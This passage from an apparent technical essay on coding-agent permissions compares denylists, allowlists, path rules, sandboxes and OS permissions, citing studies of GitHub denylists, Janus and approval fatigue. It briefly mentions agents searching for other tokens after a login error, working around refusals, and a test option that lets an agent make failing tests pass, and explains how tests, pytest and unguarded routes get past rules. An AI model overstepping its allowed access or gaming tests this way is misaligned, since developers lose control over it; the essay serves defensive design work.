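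Products usually have both lists, and the default for commands that match neither matters as much as the rules. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any unmatched shell command unless it belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands. OpenCode also asks when no rule matches, but every OpenCode agent starts with a rule that allows everything, so `ruff check` runs unless the user has added a stricter rule. *Harness Engineering* found no built-in denylist of dangerous commands in OpenCode and no model to judge risk. A gap in a user's denylist is therefore much more serious in OpenCode than in Claude Code's manual mode, where the user is still asked about the missed command.

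### A command's text and its effect

A rule that forbids the usual command for deleting files blocks that command but may not block other ways of deleting files. Chen and Lin (2026) define this difference precisely in *One Goal, Many Commands*.

A deny rule can be defined as a yes-or-no test on the text of a command and its arguments, and an operation as a function from the machine's state before a command to its state afterwards. Deleting `invoice.csv` is an operation because the file exists before the command but not after it. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same state, even if they have different names and work in different ways. The harness can test the text before anything runs, but the developer cares about the operation.

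That leads to a condition for completeness. A denylist fully blocks an operation on a given machine if

The list blocks every combination of command and arguments on the machine that performs the operation.

Chen and Lin add that the list must block at least one such command. If it blocks none, they assume its author never meant to forbid the operation. A list that blocks only some of the commands blocks the operation incompletely.

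The condition is hard to satisfy because it covers programs the list's author has never heard of. It also depends on which programs are installed, so a list that is complete on one laptop can be incomplete on another, and an update that installs a new program can make a complete list incomplete.

### A machine with ten commands

Imagine a machine with only ten commands, A to J. Six of them can't delete anything. The other four can:

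- A is the ordinary command for deleting files.
- D tidies up folders, and deletes files as it goes.
- G is a maintenance tool that hardly anybody uses.
- J runs programs, including the project's tests, and a program can delete files.

The developer wants to forbid deletion and extends the denylist one command at a time.

| Denylist | Can still delete files | Does the list block deletion? |
|---|---|---|
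| A | D, G, J | Incompletely |
| A, D | G, J | Incompletely |
| A, D, G | J | Incompletely |
| A, D, G, J | Nothing | Fully, but the agent can't run the tests |

To add G, the developer has to know that it exists. J is harder because the developer knows it well and needs it. They could try to forbid only its harmful uses, but the harm may be in the program that J runs rather than in the text of the command. If somebody installs an eleventh command that can delete files, even the list in the last row becomes incomplete.

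An allowlist on the same machine might contain the six harmless commands and J. The agent asks before running anything unlisted, so it would ask about G and the eleventh command even if the developer didn't know about either. It would run J without asking, because J is on the list.

### 1,709 denylists from GitHub

To find out how often real lists meet their condition, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from the settings files of public projects on GitHub. The lists contained 13,332 rules, about eight each. Claude Code accounted for 1,000 of the lists (sampled from more than 24,000 projects), OpenCode for 573 and Codex for 136.

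They looked at seven file operations: printing a file's contents, writing to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the documentation for each command on a standard Debian Linux machine and proposed ways the command might perform one of these operations on its own.

The researchers ran each of the model's proposals in a sandbox and checked the result. For example, to test whether a command could print a file, they put a random marker in a file and looked for it in the output. If a proposal failed, they gave the model the error and let it try again, up to five times. They used the same procedure on the commands that each denylist already blocked, to identify the operations that its author presumably wanted to forbid.

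Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed at least one command that could perform an operation they partly blocked. Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars did best on four of the seven operations, but their rates of incomplete blocking still exceeded 44%, and there were only 11 such projects. Professional maintenance doesn't seem to prevent gaps either. Anthropic built a list into Claude Code's auto mode to ensure that certain commands that can run arbitrary code always reach the judging model. Chen and Lin found a gap in that list and reported it to the company.

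The researchers tested three explanations, including that people who write the lists don't know the commands they miss. Using Debian's statistics on which software people install, they found that the lists were more likely to miss less popular commands, except for deletion commands, where popularity made almost no difference.

Another explanation was that authors leave versatile commands off their lists because those commands have good uses, as with J. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin count this as support, and it does show that versatile commands make up a large part of the problem. But some of the difference is arithmetic, since a command with three abilities can get past lists aimed at any of the three. The difference also doesn't show that authors left these commands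 off on purpose, which somebody would have to ask them.

The researchers rejected their third explanation, that a command's everyday purpose hides what else it can do, after checking whether a popular collection of short help pages mentioned the operation. Among commands whose page did, 40.1% were gaps in at least some lists, compared with 5.7% of the rest. This test is weaker than it looks, because a command whose help page mentions copying is much more likely to be able to copy at all, so that group would contain more gaps whatever the list writers were thinking. Still, the result shows that list writers could have found many of the missing commands in ordinary documentation.

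Repairing the lists would take a lot of additions for some operations and few for others:

| Operation | Commands to add, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Print a file's contents | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

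To fully block every operation that a list partly blocked, its author would have to add 180 commands on average and 603 at worst, if they named each command individually. In Claude Code, the star can also stand for the program, so a single rule could forbid any command that mentions a particular file. That rule would cover many of the 217 at once, but it would also block harmless commands that mention the file and miss commands that reach the file without naming it.

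The study undercounts gaps because a model generates only some of the ways to perform an operation, so Chen and Lin treat their figures as a lower bound. They also left out network operations, so they can't say how well lists prevent data theft. But the study may exaggerate the danger, because it assumes an attacker who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. It also counts a list as incomplete if it misses one obscure program that an honest agent would never think of using. The percentages measure how many lists a determined attacker could get around on that Debian machine, not how many accidents the lists prevent.

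The researchers also judged the denylists without considering any check that follows, arguing that people approve nearly every prompt, so asking them adds little protection. If that's right, a gap in Claude Code's manual mode is almost as serious as one in OpenCode, but it is less serious if people do read the prompts for unusual commands.

### The same warning in the sudo manual

System administrators faced this problem long before coding agents existed. The `sudo` configuration file sets which users may run which commands as the administrator or another user. An administrator can write a rule that lets a user run every command except certain ones.

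Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)* manual, from 2025, warns that subtracting commands from "all" is generally not effective and that such restrictions are "advisory at best". A patch to the manual that CentOS kept for sudo 1.8.6p3, released in 2012, already said that allowing "all but a few" commands rarely works as intended.

The parallel is imperfect because the manual addresses the case of a person who wants the administrator's powers and will look for a way to get them, while an agent fixing an invoice usually has no such aim. But whatever the user's motive, according to the manual, a program started by `sudo` can do anything, including start other programs.

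On most systems, `sudo` can check each new program as it starts, not just the command the user typed, which would catch a permitted program that launches a forbidden one. This checking doesn't restrict reading or writing files from within a shell, and some programs don't work properly under it.

### Allowing a test runner means trusting the tests

Pytest is the same kind of program as J, as the planted `conftest.py` example showed. Build tools are similar, since `npm run build` runs whatever the project's configuration file stores under the name "build". When the developer allows either command, they also allow all the code it runs, including anything the agent has just written.

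An exact rule, like the one the Cursor user asked for, doesn't change this, because the program that runs can be different every time even when the text of the command is the same.

Exact rules help when the danger is in the command itself. Some development tools run other commands inside a prepared environment, so a wildcard rule for such a tool allows every command it can launch. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate rule for each inner command the agent needs, naming both the tool and that command.

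*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested systems that approve or block agents' commands. The same command can have different effects in different project folders, but an approver that checks only the text receives the same input each time. In the paper's tests, these approvers blocked commands both where they were dangerous and where they were safe. Approvers that used predicted effects allowed less harm but wrongly blocked safe commands just as often. Using the command's actual effects reduced both problems, which favours designs like YoloFS that run the command first and then decide whether to keep the result.

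In the `sudo` configuration file, an administrator can tie permission to a script's content by attaching a checksum. `sudo` then refuses to run the script if anybody has changed it. This suits a backup script that changes once a year, but for an agent whose job is to edit the code, the checksum would fail after every edit.

A judging model can also examine more than the text of a command. Cursor's can read files on the developer's machine, such as a script that the command is about to run. The model may still misread the script, and Cursor warns that it sometimes allows actions the user would have blocked. Zed's *Sandboxing* says that tool permissions are of limited use for complicated scripts and turns to operating-system limits for those cases.

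Codex's rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox, and "allow" means the command runs there without a prompt. A developer who adds pytest to the allowlist to avoid interruptions therefore gives the tests more access than they would have with no rule. If the tests work inside the sandbox, it's better to leave pytest off the list.

Allowing pytest can still be reasonable. Developers already run the same tests by hand, and they could get little done without trusting their own project. But the same command is riskier when a stranger has just contributed the tests.

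### What the lists still do well

Anthropic says a deny or ask rule in Claude Code covers the form of the command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule is still useful against accidents, because most of them take that form. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected contained far more plain mistakes than cases of injected text.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of the rules around one set of coding agents, reports counts from actual sessions. A guard that compared commands with text patterns blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions (which delete a folder and everything in it) and all four attempted force-pushes, which can overwrite other people's work in a shared repository. The guard was incomplete by Chen and Lin's standard, but it stopped most of these commands. It also blocked a harmless documentation edit because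 the command quoted a forbidden one. The counts don't show how many of the 13 deletions would have done damage, since agents often have good reason to delete temporary folders.

Lists are more useful when few commands can perform an operation, as with changing a file's permissions, or when the agent nearly always uses the same one. They are least useful for operations like reading a file, where an agent that is refused one command has a couple of hundred others to try.

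A rule also records what somebody wanted. File permissions on the laptop allow the developer to push, but they don't record that the agent shouldn't. A team can record this in a rule that denies `git push *`, keep the rule in version control with the code, and discuss it like any other change. Codex lets the author attach a reason to a rule and may display it when the rule blocks something. OpenAI suggests that the reason for a ban should name an acceptable alternative, which gives the agent another way to finish its task. Authors can also include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these when it loads the rules, exposing prefixes that are too broad or too narrow before the agent runs anything.

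Finally, a rule can require a person's approval before a command runs. This works best for commands that an agent seldom needs and that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release. The developer only has to know in advance that they'll want to review the command, not whether a particular use of it will be right. In Claude Code, an ask rule for `git push` prompts the user even when the command would run in a sandbox that otherwise makes prompts unnecessary.

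## Where the harness's rules and the system's real permissions differ

Many harnesses also have path rules, which limit the files an agent may open. Suppose the developer of the web shop lets the agent's file tool read only the files in `~/shop` and `/etc`. The `/etc` directory holds Linux's settings, which the agent may need to check.

The kernel checks permissions independently of the harness's rules, so the two checks can give different results for the same file. A divergence is a difference between what the rules permit and what the agent's processes can do.

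| | The operating system allows the read | The operating system forbids the read |
|---|---|---|
| The rule allows it | `tests/test_invoice.py`: the agent reads the test, and nobody is misled | `/etc/shadow`, the system's password file: anyone who goes by the rules expects the read to work, but it fails |
| The rule forbids it | The SSH key: the developer thinks the agent can't read it, but pytest can | A backup in `/root`, the administrator's folder: nobody is misled, unless the developer tries out the rule on this file and takes the kernel's refusal as proof that the rule works |

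The failed read of `/etc/shadow` does little harm, perhaps wasting a few rounds. The SSH key case is serious because the developer may trust a rule that doesn't work and leave the agent running unattended. This case is also common in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

### One unguarded route is enough

An agent can usually reach a file by several routes, such as the harness's file tool or a program started from the shell. Let P be the set of files that the agent's processes can read, R₁ the set that the harness's rules permit on the first route, R₂ the set they permit on the second, and so on.

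On any one route, the agent gets a file only if both the rules and the operating system allow it, so the file has to be in both R and P (written R ∩ P). But the agent needs only one route that works. Its total access is therefore everything it can get by at least one of them, which is the union (∪) of the separate results:

Total access = (R₁ ∩ P) ∪ (R₂ ∩ P) ∪ …

If a route has no path rules, its R contains every file, so R ∩ P equals P. The total is then also P, however strict the rules on the other routes are.

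Five files and two routes are enough to see it:

| File | In P? | Route 1: file tool | Route 2: pytest, no path rules | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/shop/tests/test_invoice.py` | Yes | Permitted | Permitted | Yes, by both routes |
| `~/payroll/salaries.csv` | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted | Yes, through pytest |
| The SSH key | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted | Yes, through pytest |
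| `/etc/shadow` | No | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| `/root/backup.tar` | No | Forbidden | Permitted | No |

The file tool can read one of the five files, and pytest can read three, including that one. Together they can read three files, which is exactly P. If the developer deleted all the path rules, the total would still be three.

A developer who relies only on rules to keep the SSH key from the agent has to block every route to it, including routes they haven't thought of. Removing the key from P blocks all of them at once.

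The formula gives everything an agent could do, which may be much more than it will do. An agent that is refused by the file tool may well stop trying to get the key. The formula also assumes that every route has the same P. If only the shell runs in a sandbox, each route has its own P, and the developer has to work out each intersection separately before combining them.

It also assumes that the rules don't change. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that, to find out whether a user could access a file, it isn't enough to check the user's permissions on that file. One also has to check whether the user can change those permissions, or change who may change them. A harness often keeps its rules in a settings file that belongs to `dev`, so a process running as `dev` can rewrite them. Claude Code's sandbox addresses this by blocking writes to the harness's own settings files, even inside the project.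 According to Anthropic, no setting can exempt those files unless it turns off the sandbox's file restrictions altogether.

The general requirement is complete mediation, another design principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper: "Every access to every object must be checked". The kernel checks its own permissions whenever a program opens a file by name. The harness checks tool calls rather than individual accesses, so one call that runs pytest may open hundreds of files without the harness checking any of them.

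A harness can get closer to complete mediation, in which every access is checked, by giving the agent fewer ways to access files. Pi does this when a user limits it to reading and searching, but then the agent can't run tests. The alternative is to enforce path rules beneath all of the agent's tools, as YoloFS does in the filesystem. Path rules can therefore apply to every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, provided that something other than the harness's file tool enforces them.

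### Claude Code's file tools and its shell

Claude Code has both kinds of control and applies them to different tools. Its file tools, such as Read and Edit, run inside the harness and follow path rules. Its shell commands run as separate processes, which an optional sandbox can restrict. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

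A sandbox that restricts an agent's shell commands may not restrict its other tools. The `denyRead` setting in Anthropic's sandbox hides a path from sandboxed commands, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that it doesn't stop the Read tool. The list of web domains that sandboxed commands may contact doesn't limit the agent's web-fetching tool either.

Path rules have the opposite gap. A rule against reading a file covers the file tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognizes (such as `cat` and `sed`), and command-line redirects to or from the file. It doesn't cover a search of a whole folder that never names the file, or a program that opens the file itself. Anthropic tells users to turn on the sandbox for those cases.

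For the SSH key, the settings work out like this:

| What the developer sets | File tools | Shell commands, sandbox off | Shell commands, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against reading `~/.ssh` | Blocked | Blocked only if Claude Code recognizes the access | Blocked |
| A `denyRead` entry for `~/.ssh` | Not blocked by this entry | Not blocked | Blocked |
| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Blocked | Not blocked in the same way; some commands bring up a prompt | Usually blocked |

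The first row is the strongest because Claude Code now copies path rules into the sandbox. Bans on reading go into `denyRead`, rules that allow or forbid editing go into the lists of writable and protected paths, and rules about web domains go into the network lists. Claude Code doesn't copy sandbox settings back into the rules, so a developer who wants to protect the key with a single line should write it as a path rule and turn on the sandbox.

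Sharing the settings removes much of the divergence, but it spreads permissions as well as bans. Suppose the developer allows edits in `~/payroll/reports` to stop the edit tool from asking each time. With the sandbox on, every sandboxed script can now write there too. Similarly, when a shell command needs a new web host and the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for the web-fetching tool, which can then access that host too.

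The two layers also interpret paths differently. In a path rule, `/home/dev/.ssh` starts from the project folder, so it refers to a folder inside `~/shop` that doesn't exist. The developer has to write `//home/dev/.ssh` to mean the real one. In the sandbox's lists, a single slash already means the top of the filesystem, so a `denyRead` entry that works there can protect nothing when copied into a path rule.

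On Linux, a Claude Code editing rule with a wildcard doesn't apply to sandboxed commands unless the wildcard is a `/**` at the end. A rule against editing files whose names end in `.lock` would stop the edit tool, but sandboxed shell commands could still change those files. Claude Code warns about such rules in its sandbox panel, so a developer who doesn't open the panel may miss the warning.

The names of settings can also mislead. The read setting in the table also applies to sandboxed commands in most set-ups. Despite its similar name, the write setting, `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, covers only the harness's editing tools, and Anthropic tells users to rely on the sandbox to limit where shell commands write.

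Anyone who writes instructions for others has to keep up with changes to these rules. According to the University of Vermont's guide, last updated in August 2026, an entry allowing reads in the sandbox overrides an entry denying them. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the entry with the narrower path applies. The guide may have been right for an earlier version.

Some routes lie outside both the path rules and the sandbox. Hooks, which are commands the user has set to run at certain moments, have the developer's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the model extra tools. A rule can block the agent from calling an MCP tool, but once a call is allowed, neither control limits which files the server opens. To put every route behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its separate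 sandbox program, which gives every route the same smaller P in the formula.

Path rules can "genuinely block the tool call", as course slides from UT Austin put it, but blocking the call doesn't guarantee that the file is protected.

### Why a path is a weak basis for a rule

Even when the harness checks an access, it has to work out which file the path leads to. Ordinary permissions avoid much of this problem because the owner and permission bits belong to the file itself. If the developer renames `~/payroll` to `~/wages`, the salary file inside keeps its permission bits, but a rule that forbids `~/payroll` no longer covers it.

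Links can make a rule appear to cover files outside the folder it names. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. If `~/shop/samples` is a link to a folder in `~/payroll`, a rule that allows everything in `~/shop` appears to cover part of the payroll project too. Claude Code guards against this by checking both the link and its destination against the rules. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If only one matches, the harness asks for permission or refuses. This check works less well for a hard link, which is a second ordinary name for the same file and has no destination to look up.

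Relative paths depend on the process's current folder, so `../payroll/salaries.csv` leads to the salary file from `~/shop` but probably to nothing from anywhere else. Rules can be relative too. In Claude Code, a ban on reading `.env`, a common name for a file of passwords, applies in the current folder and everything below it. If an agent starts in `~/shop`, the ban stops it from using the Read tool on the shop's `.env` file but not on the one in `~/payroll`.

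Two processes can follow the same path correctly and reach different files. For example, a command running in a container may have its own `/etc`, separate from the one the harness uses.

The harness's check can also be out of date by the time the file is opened. The harness checks the path, approves the command and starts a process, which opens the file a moment later. If something changes a link or moves a folder in the meantime, the process opens a different file from the one the harness approved. The kernel's own permission check avoids this problem because the kernel finds the file and checks its permissions in the same operation.

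For an automatic rule, the gap between checking a command and running it is usually a fraction of a second, and it will seldom affect an agent that isn't trying to exploit it. With an approval prompt, the gap lasts at least until the developer answers. Many projects have a link, such as `current`, that a build script points at the newest version. If the script changes the link before the developer answers, the developer may approve something different from what the agent proposed. An approval that the harness saves for later use can be months out of date.

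### What went wrong in Janus

Programmers have tried to add a second layer of control on top of Unix before. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes he and his colleagues made while building Janus, a tool for restricting programs they didn't trust.

Janus intercepts a program's requests to the kernel, a technique called system-call interposition. When the program tries to open a file, a small kernel module pauses it and passes the details to a separate program outside the kernel. That second program checks the request against a policy file, and the module then allows the request or returns an error. This lets Janus check individual file accesses, which a harness that reads command lines can't do.

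Janus still went wrong in several ways, one of which was keeping its own copy of information that the kernel already had. It recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, but missed one of the ways a program can change its connections, so the record could become wrong. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody found the mistake until a rewrite years later. The solution was to get the connection type from the kernel instead of keeping a separate record.

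Another problem was that Janus duplicated the kernel's work by using its own code to determine which file a path referred to. That code did not handle some complications with links and differing views of the filesystem. The developers eventually had the kernel module call the kernel's own function in the context of the program making the request. This identified the right file and removed several hundred lines from the part of Janus that applied the policy. Garfinkel advises developers to avoid duplicating the operating system's code "at all costs".

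Race conditions, where something changes after it is checked but before it is used, were harder to eliminate. To deal with links, the developers considered forbidding programs from creating certain links, then from creating or renaming any links, and finally refusing access through links. Each rule seemed to respond to the failure of the previous one, but still missed a case. Garfinkel concludes that forbidding selected operations can't solve the problem in general.

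Janus also had to handle indirect access, in which a program gets another program to fetch something for it. Coding agents have the same problem with Docker, whose background service often has far more access than the developer's account. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands talk to that service in effect gives them access to the host system. The formula's P has to include whatever these other programs will do on request.

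Finally, blocking an operation can itself cause harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and drop them before doing anything risky. If a monitor blocks that step and the program doesn't check the result, it keeps running with more power than its author intended. This matters less for a harness, which usually blocks a whole command before it starts.

Better tools haven't eliminated these problems. *Clair Obscur*, by Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou, examined recent software for intercepting system calls and found that earlier designs can't reliably catch every call.

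Janus was designed to confine programs that might be hostile, and several of its failures require two programs working together to defeat it. A coding agent that makes an honest mistake won't coordinate programs this way, so the races are weaker evidence against using path rules to prevent accidents than against using them to stop prompt injection. The copying errors matter in both cases, because a harness that misinterprets a path can make the wrong decision about an ordinary request.

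### When the difference is deliberate

A defender of rules can reply that much of this difference is intentional, since rules that exactly matched the operating system's permissions would have no effect. For example, a developer forbids the agent to run `git push` because the account can push, and the developer still wants to push from that account.

In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to want limits that a system's standard permissions can't express, such as allowing access only on weekdays between nine and four, or allowing changes to a file only if two users agree. They used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A coding agent's approval prompt does much the same job.

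But they proposed enforcing a limit of this kind through a protected subsystem, a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly. A harness's file tools would meet this condition if they were the only way to reach the files, but they don't meet it as long as pytest can open the same files directly.

Saltzer and Schroeder classify controls that lack this property as "mistake prevention". They write that such controls may be good enough that anyone who gets past them probably did so on purpose, but that it would be wrong to claim the controls provide any security. For coding agents, even the inference about intent is doubtful. When an agent works around a refusal so it can finish its task, nobody has decided to break the rule, but the workaround isn't quite an accident either.

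So a stricter rule is fine when the developer knows that it covers only one route and accepts that. This is often true of a rule that makes the agent ask before pushing. But if the developer leaves an SSH key on the laptop because a rule bans the agent from reading it, a single read by another route defeats the rule's purpose.

The developer can test whether the rule keeps the agent out of the forbidden folder by putting a harmless file there. They ask the agent to read the file with its file tool, then to write and run a test that opens it. If the file tool is blocked but the test succeeds, the agent can still read the file by running code.

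## What rule lists cost in upkeep, blocked work and approval prompts

A rule that works when the developer tests it may be stale three months later, meaning it no longer fits the developer's tools, project or task. Teams switch tools, developers move folders, and updates change what a command can do.

Some stale rules permit too much, and others block work that the agent needs to do. The same change can cause both problems:

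| What changes | A rule that now permits too much | A rule that now gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The team replaces pip with uv, another program for installing Python libraries | "Ask before `pip install`" doesn't cover `uv add` | "Allow `pytest *`" doesn't cover `uv run pytest` |
| A pytest plugin adds an option that overwrites a test's expected result | "Allow `pytest *`" lets the agent make the failing test pass this way | An exact rule for the old test command doesn't match once the project needs a new option |
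| The developer moves both projects into `~/work` | The ban on reading `~/payroll` protects a folder that no longer exists | Permission to edit `~/shop` doesn't cover the shop's new location |
| The task ends | Permission to push, saved for one release, still applies | A ban on changing the database, meant for one week, still applies |

People fix the rules in the right-hand column because those rules interrupt them, but nothing draws their attention to the rules in the middle column. If the developer edits the list only after an interruption, the list will tend to grow more permissive.

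### Approvals saved for one task

When a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic, the rule applies in every later session anywhere in the same repository, while approval to edit files ends with the session. So if a developer clicks "don't ask again" to get a release out, the agent can still use that permission months later.

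UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of these settings files from public GitHub projects. Of these, 22.2% let the agent run `rm` with any arguments, 19.7% allowed `git push`, and 14.5% allowed any Python script. UpGuard warns that a broad rule stays in the file once the user has added it.

Some of these users may have needed `rm` every day, so the counts don't show how many of the rules were stale. People normally keep this file out of their repositories, so those who published it may be less careful than most. UpGuard found deny rules in only 1.1% of the files, but the share of users with such rules is probably higher, because they can keep them in other settings files. The potentially dangerous command allowed most often was `find`, in 29% of the files. UpGuard calls it dangerous because it can start other programs, but in the current version of Claude Code, a general permission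 for `find` no longer lets it do that without a prompt.

Saved approvals can also store secrets. If the agent puts a password or token in a command and the user permanently approves it, the harness may save the whole command. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 npm packages. The scan found 428 packages with a Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files included credentials, some of them tokens for publishing to npm. Deleting the rule doesn't cancel the token, so its owner has to revoke it as well.

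### Old groups and forgotten tokens

Operating-system permissions also become outdated. Suppose the developer once helped with payroll for a month, and an administrator added `dev` to a group that can read the payroll backups. If nobody removes `dev` from the group, every process the agent starts can read those backups. The cloud token on the laptop might also date from a migration that finished two years ago.

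A person is unlikely to use access they have forgotten about, but an agent may find it while looking for a way past a login error, as in the incident from Anthropic's log where an agent searched for other tokens. A developer who drops the harness's rules therefore still has to keep the agent's permissions up to date.

There is less of it, though. Removing `dev` from the group takes the access away from every program the developer runs, including any coding agent, while each harness has its own rules to correct. (Processes that are already running keep their old groups, so the developer also has to restart a long agent session.)

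### What office allowlists already cost

Companies met the same upkeep problem when they began to restrict which programs could run on office computers. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, explain the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Whitelisting" is an older word for allowlisting. The software needs a way to recognize each listed program, and every way has a price:

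| The list recognizes a program by | When the program gets an update | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its folder | It usually keeps working | Any file in the folder can run, so only administrators should be able to add files |
| Its file name | It usually keeps working | A harmful file can have the same name |
| Its file size | It may need a new entry | An attacker can make a harmful file the same size |
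| Its publisher, confirmed by a digital signature | It keeps working unless the publisher changes its signing key | Old versions with known flaws can run too |
| Its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents | It needs a new entry | Old versions can run until somebody removes their entries |

Of these, the hash is the most exact and takes the most work to maintain. If nobody adds the new hash after an update, the program stops working. If nobody removes the old one, a version with known security flaws can still run. Sedgewick and colleagues say that combining signatures and hashes is generally the most accurate option but can be a significant burden to maintain. Many products reduce the work by letting the administrator name trusted updaters, whose files join the list automatically, but an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can also add programs.

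A command rule such as `pytest *` identifies a program by its name, which the guide says nobody should rely on alone. Command rules also depend on the arguments, which change more often than the name, so the developer has to keep updating the rules even though they identify programs weakly. Identifying pytest by its hash wouldn't help much, because the code that matters is in the tests.

According to Sedgewick and colleagues, allowlisting is most practical on centrally managed computers that run a consistent set of programs, and generally not feasible on unmanaged home and small-office machines. Organizations should expect to need dedicated staff for it, as they do for antivirus software. A developer's laptop may be centrally managed, but the commands an agent runs there vary widely, and usually only the developer is available to maintain the agent's command list.

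The guide is from 2015 and concerns harmful software, so developers can't use it to estimate how many hours a coding agent's list will take. Its advice to begin in audit mode still applies. This mode records what runs without blocking anything, so administrators can find gaps in the list before those gaps stop anyone's work.

### Eighty patterns and then a blanket permission

*Stop asking me*, one developer's account of using Claude Code, begins during a production release. The harness had just prompted the developer for the fourteenth time to approve a command that reads server logs. The developer had already approved the command several times in the same session.

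The developer tried to solve this with precise rules, writing templates with more than 80 patterns and spending a week experimenting with colons, spaces and wildcards. The prompts continued, especially for lines that joined several commands. In April, the developer gave up and allowed every shell command, file edit and web request. The only three bans left were on forms of `rm -rf` that would delete the whole disk or the home folder, so the agent could still delete a folder inside the home folder with a command like `rm -rf ~/payroll`.

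One of the developer's projects had accumulated 226 saved approvals, some containing tokens. Replacing that file with the blanket permission took five minutes. Two weeks after the developer cut the list to six lines, it had more than 130 specific entries again, because they had gone back to approving commands without noticing the file grow.

The 80 patterns may not have caused all the prompts. The developer later added that Claude Code checks the parts of a joined command separately, and that changing folder can require its own permission. But this uncertainty is also part of the upkeep burden, because after a week of work the developer still couldn't tell which rule was responsible for a prompt.

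The developer still prefers broad shell access for development work but admits that three bans on deletion don't protect a cloud account or a database. They now recommend reviewing saved approvals every week.

### When the harness blocks needed work

A false denial blocks an action that the task needed and the user would have accepted. A prompt that the user accepts is only an interruption, but the same action is falsely denied if nobody is there to answer or if the harness refuses instead of asking. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses everything it would otherwise ask about. According to *Stop asking me*, this includes the agent's own questions to the user, so the agent may leave a job unfinished because it couldn't get an answer.

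Narrow rules cause many of these refusals. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the agent download from GitHub with `curl`, a common download program. The rule specifies an address that begins with `http://`. It doesn't match the same address with `https://` or a command that puts an option before the address, though the user would accept both.

The clearest measurements of false denials are for a model that judges actions, rather than a rule list. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code's auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions. The full process, in which the model checks the flagged actions more carefully, blocked 0.4%.

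Comparable rates for hand-written lists are hard to find, and a rate from one project wouldn't apply to a project with other tools. Developers also never hear about many false denials, because the agent finds another way to do the job. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that blocking authorized programs could seriously disrupt an organization's work, but they give no rate either.

### A day of 400 commands

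A calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of the burden. Suppose the agent proposes 400 commands in a working day. The task needs 398 of them, and the developer would refuse the other two. The allowlist covers either 90% or 98% of the commands, and in both cases it excludes the two bad ones. Each prompt takes the developer 30 seconds, including the time to return to other work.

| | 90% coverage | 98% coverage |
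|---|---|---|
| Commands that run without a prompt | 360 | 392 |
| Commands that the list doesn't cover | 40 | 8 |
| Minutes lost if the developer answers every prompt | 20 | 4 |
| False denials if the harness refuses instead of asking | 38 | 6 |
| Share of prompts a developer who makes no mistakes would approve | 95% | 75% |

The daily total depends heavily on the assumed 30 seconds per prompt. Prompts from the shorter list take up about three minutes a day if the developer clicks "approve" within five seconds, but 80 minutes if each one breaks their concentration for two minutes.

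The longer list saves 16 minutes a day, so it takes four working days to recover an hour spent writing it. Recovering 40 hours of tuning would take 150 working days, and by then some rules would be stale.

To get from 90% to 98%, the developer could add a precise rule for each of the 32 commands, or take a minute to add `python *` and a few more broad rules like it. The broad rules might also cover the two bad commands, which would then run without a prompt. The developer would see even fewer prompts and count that as an improvement.

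### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August, when it announced auto mode as the default, it put the figure at 97%. The company regards these rates as a sign of approval fatigue, which means people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't show that. In the invented day with 90% coverage, a developer who judged every prompt correctly would approve 95% of the 40 prompts. One who rejected two at random would also approve 95%, but would stop a bad command only about once every ten days. Telling the two developers apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

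A rising approval rate is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code changes submitted by agents. As reviewers gained experience, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share asking for changes fell by half. Fatigue could explain both shifts, but the reviews also took longer, which doesn't fit with hasty approval. The paper suggests that experienced reviewers may have had a longer backlog or given the agents' routine changes a lower priority.

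Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently read some of what the harness shows them. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, so we can't tell from this comparison how many dangerous commands they miss.

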